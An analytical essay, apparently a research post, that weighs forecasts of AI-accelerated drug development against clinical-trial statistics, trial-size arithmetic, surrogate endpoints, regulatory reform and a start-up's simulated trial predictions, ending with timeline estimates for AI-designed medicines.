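The Phase I gain may not be real progress. Across the whole industry, more than 75% of drugs passed Phase I in 2006–08, but fewer than 40% did in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes the fall largely to companies now looking for early signs of benefit in Phase I and dropping drugs that show none. An AI company that advanced every safe drug could therefore match the old rate without better drugs, and its drugs might be no more likely to be approved.

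Narasimhan hopes AI will raise the approval rate from 8% to 12%. Reuters gives 12% as the industry's current rate, so forecasts like this mean little without their starting point. Citeline's figure is low partly because it counts a drug separately for each disease, so a drug that fails in two diseases and succeeds in a third counts as two failures and one success. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, warn that multiplying phase-by-phase rates can introduce bias, and instead compare the number of drugs entering Phase I with the number approved.

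At Citeline's rates, raising Phase II success from 28% to 42% would by itself achieve the 50% relative gain that Narasimhan hopes for. The gain would also depend on the disease, because the likelihood of approval ranges from 4.5% for respiratory drugs to 19.1% for blood disorder drugs.

### Whether trials could take a year

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei suggested that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he has confused how often trials succeed with how long they last. A company that is almost certain its drug works still has to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results. Teslo co-founded a project that campaigns for trial reform, so she has an interest in showing that regulation is the obstacle.

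Amodei's idea has more to it than her reply allows, because a very effective drug needs a smaller trial. In a trial that counts events such as fractures or heart attacks, the number of events needed is roughly

*events ≈ 31 / (ln HR)²*

where *HR*, the hazard ratio, is the rate of events with the drug divided by the rate without it. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect when the two groups are equal in size. A drug that prevents 30% of events needs about 247 of them to prove itself, while one that prevents 70% needs only about 22.

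If 2% of untreated people break a bone each year, a trial of the weaker drug would need about 4,800 people for three years. A trial of the stronger one would need about 1,700 people for one year, assuming the drug worked from the first day. The same arithmetic helped the COVID-19 vaccines, which prevented most infections at a time when infections were common. BIO pointed out that the speed of their development was not the norm, and Smith and colleagues excluded COVID-19 programmes from their analysis because the circumstances were unique.

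But a small, short trial reveals little about safety. If *n* people take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the trial can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*n*. In the one-year trial, 850 people would take the stronger drug, so a fatal reaction in one person in 1,000 could easily go unnoticed. Harms that take years to appear would go unnoticed no matter how many people enrolled.

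#### The fastest recent drugs

Even the fastest ordinary programmes take much longer than a year. In Smith and colleagues' figures, which cover only drugs that succeeded, the fastest tenth of cancer drugs took less than about 4.9 years from Phase I to approval, and the fastest immunology drugs took up to 6.2 years.

Sotorasib, a lung cancer drug from Amgen, took about 2.8 years, the shortest time among the case studies. It acts on a well-known mutation, so doctors could select patients likely to respond. Amgen expanded its first trial as soon as the drug showed signs of working, instead of stopping to plan a second one. The FDA accepted tumour shrinkage, which occurred in about 36% of patients, as evidence that the drug worked, and reviewed it in about five months.

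The FDA granted this approval on the condition that Amgen run further trials. The approval came sooner partly because Amgen did not first have to show that sotorasib helped patients live longer, which is what patients would most like to know. In a later trial, sotorasib delayed the disease slightly more than chemotherapy did, but the trial did not show that patients lived longer.

A&O Shearman's *AI In Life Sciences* (2026), a law firm's account of an industry panel, suggests that AI could help companies replace three sequential phases with more integrated trials. Sotorasib's development shows that companies can do this without AI, at least when the drug has a visible effect on a well-defined group of patients.

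#### Recruitment and waiting

A more ordinary way to shorten trials is to waste less time. If companies eliminated the 17 months of gaps between trials and halved recruitment in three successive trials, they would save

*17 + 3 × (16.3 / 2) ≈ 41 months*

or nearly three and a half years. That is more than Narasimhan's forecast requires, and patients would not have to spend any less time under observation. Teslo agrees that AI can help with this at the margins but doubts that it can do much without regulatory reform.

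#### Earlier signs of benefit

Some trials could finish sooner if they measured a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that stands in for the outcome that matters to patients. In cystic fibrosis, the amount of salt in a patient's sweat is one such sign.

A bad surrogate endpoint can make an ineffective drug look effective. Novartis's pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle in the blood linked to heart disease. In September 2026 Novartis announced that the drug had not reduced major heart attacks or strokes in a late-stage trial. If regulators had accepted lower lipoprotein(a) as proof that the drug worked, patients might have received it years before this result, without benefiting from it.

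Establishing a good surrogate can also take a long time. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have bone density accepted as an endpoint for osteoporosis drugs. She blames the delay on data scattered among companies, a slow regulatory process, and the lack of a reward for work that every competitor could use. AI could analyse the data quickly once somebody had persuaded the companies to share it.

#### Slow diseases

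Osteoporosis is Teslo's best evidence that better drug candidates do not guarantee faster progress. Researchers can test drugs on rats whose ovaries they have removed, and the results predict unusually well how the drugs will work in women after menopause. By her figures, 84% of osteoporosis drugs succeed in Phase III, compared with 58% of all drugs. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development. A Phase III trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion, because fractures are infrequent and researchers have to wait for them to happen.

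This is evidence that high predictive validity is not enough to attract investment. It does not refute Amodei, because a drug that prevented nearly all fractures would need a much smaller trial. But existing osteoporosis drugs already work fairly well, and many are cheap generics, which may deter investors as much as the trials do.

Trial length also affects which drugs companies try to make. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which estimated that getting a drug to market one year sooner increases investment by 7 to 23%. If AI makes drug candidates plentiful while trials stay slow, companies may concentrate even more on diseases where trials give quick results, and ageing would attract less money than its effect on health justifies.

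#### What regulators could change

Teslo recommends that the United States adopt something like Australia's system for early trials. There, an ethics committee reviews the science and the company notifies the regulator, which can still inspect or stop the trial. Industry leaders told her informally that Australian sites start dosing patients about twice as fast as American ones.

The FDA's review before a first trial takes 30 days, less than 1% of a ten-year programme, so removing it would not bring approvals much closer. Most of the time saved would have to come from simpler preparation. The stronger argument for the reform is that quick, small trials would supply the human data that AI lacks, and so improve the choice of later drugs.

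Around the start of October 2026, American health regulators announced initiatives to speed up clinical trials. A federal health official told Reuters that the initiatives could create a path for predictive AI in clinical development. The FDA has also published draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their submissions, according to Roland.

Narasimhan thinks drug development would speed up dramatically only if regulators became convinced that AI can predict how a drug behaves in the body. He doesn't expect that soon, and told the Financial Times that companies would still have to test drugs in animals and then in people. He estimates that scientists understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body.

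### Simulated trials

Some companies already claim to predict trial results. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, simulates patients who match a trial's entry criteria and models their response to the drug. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials before their results were known. Five of the first six were correct, according to the Reuters report that KSL carried in October.

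The company correctly predicted success for a melanoma vaccine from Moderna and Merck and for Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine. It also predicted that Novartis's del-desiran would fail in a rare muscle disease, that Novo Nordisk's ziltivekimab would fail in its first heart trial, and that AstraZeneca and Ionis's heart drug Wainua would have only a weak benefit. It wrongly predicted that pelacarsen would succeed, and said afterwards that it had not allowed for inherited differences in the size of the lipoprotein.

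Someone guessing by tossing a coin would do at least this well with a probability of

*(6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 7/64 ≈ 11%*

A coin flip is also too weak a baseline. If Wainua counts as a failure, four of the six drugs failed, so always predicting failure would have been right four times. But the del-desiran prediction went against expert opinion. Narasimhan had forecast peak sales of $5 billion a year for del-desiran, and Novartis's shares fell 11% when the drug failed.

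BioinvestGPT also predicted that four trials due to report by the end of 2026 would fail: two Phase III trials of Biogen's litifilimab in lupus, and Phase II trials of zasocitinib in Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. At Citeline's success rates, the chance that all four fail is about 10% if the results are independent. The true chance is probably higher, because a drug that fails in one trial is more likely to fail in a similar one. A forecaster who always predicted failure might be right 60% of the time, and it would take about 42 predictions to distinguish that forecaster from one who is right 80% of the time.

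If the simulations really were that good, they would be extremely valuable. Imagine one that is right five times in six, whether or not a drug works, and a company that uses it to decide which drugs enter Phase II. The success rate there would rise from 28% to

*(0.28 × 5/6) / (0.28 × 5/6 + 0.72 × 1/6) ≈ 66%*

The company would also discard one in six of its good drugs. Biogen's Diana Gallagher told Reuters that this is a particular danger in lupus, where regulators have approved only two biologic drugs, so a program that learns from past trials may be biased toward predicting failure.

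Simulation would save money and spare patients from taking drugs that don't work. It would shorten the trials of drugs that do work only if regulators accepted the simulation as evidence. Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, which also sells trial simulations, thinks human trials will always be necessary. He expects that between 2027 and 2029 it will probably become unethical to run a trial that AI predicts will fail. BioinvestGPT predicts that a Takeda drug will fail in two diseases. Takeda's head of research, Andy Plump, said "I don't think we are near" definitive predictions.

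### From an AI date to a medicine

The firmest dates are for drugs already in development. Rentosertib, the first medicine for which AI chose both a new target and the molecule, could be approved in early 2031 if its Phase III trial produces results in October 2029 and the review takes the average 1.3 years. A drug from Isomorphic Labs that entered trials in 2027 would arrive in about 2035 at the median pace, or around the end of 2029 if it moved as fast as sotorasib.

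The simplest way to estimate when drugs designed by future AI could arrive is to add the development time to the year the AI arrives. The table uses 2028, when Metaculus forecasters expect "weakly general AI", and 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert date for AGI. Neither event is the same as Amodei's "powerful AI", so each estimate assumes that AI able to run drug discovery arrives in the same year as the forecast event.

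| Time from starting a project to approval | AI arrives in 2028 | AI arrives in 2050 | Progress in AI's first ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years, as now | 2040 | 2062 | 10 years' worth |
| 8 years, with instant discovery or on Narasimhan's forecast | 2036 | 2058 | 28 years' worth |
| 3 years, with near-instant discovery and trials as fast as sotorasib's | 2031 | 2053 | 73 years' worth |
| 2 years, with one year of trials and one for everything else | 2030 | 2052 | 82 years' worth |

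The last column separates how long each medicine takes from how many arrive each year. A long delay postpones the first results, but it doesn't prevent a large number of medicines from arriving afterwards. If *L* is the delay in years and output then rises by a factor of *m*, the progress made in the first decade, in years at the old pace, is

*L + m(10 − L)*

In this column, *m* is ten, the speed-up Amodei expects in discovery. With a delay of eight years, a tenfold speed-up would produce only 28 years' worth of progress in the first decade, but 100 years' worth in the second. Reaching 50 years' worth in the first decade with the same delay would take a 21-fold increase in output. Amodei's forecast for medicine therefore depends on short trials as well as faster discovery.

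A tenfold increase in medicines would also require many more patients in clinical trials. If success rates rose to 75% in Phase I and 45% in Phase II but stayed the same in Phase III, companies would have to put about four times as many drugs into Phase I, six times as many into Phase II and ten times as many into Phase III. Trials could run short of hospitals and volunteers before most of those drugs reached approval.

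Failed attempts would add further delay. At today's pace, a company that learns at the end of Phase II that it chose the wrong target has lost about six years to trials. Trying several drugs at once reduces this risk. With a 17% likelihood of approval, ten drugs have an 84% chance of producing at least one medicine, compared with 50% at today's 6.7%. These figures assume that the drugs fail independently, which would not be true of drugs against the same target.

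The dates could also be too late. AI can be useful before it becomes general, and some of the medicines approved in the 2030s will come from systems that exist now. AI may also find new uses for approved drugs, as BenevolentAI did with baricitinib, and these new uses can skip much of the early work and safety testing.

The delay between transformative AI and new medicines also depends on when the AI arrives. If it arrives in 2050, regulators and companies will have had 24 years to develop surrogate endpoints, collect human data and reorganise trials, so drug development will probably be faster than it is now. If it arrives in 2028, most of its first drugs will go through a system much like today's.

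For diseases that develop slowly, even the shortest delay in the table may be too optimistic. If AI designed a drug in 2028 to prevent Alzheimer's disease in healthy 50-year-olds, researchers might have to wait until the mid-2040s to see how many of them stayed well, unless they had found a reliable earlier sign of whether the drug works.
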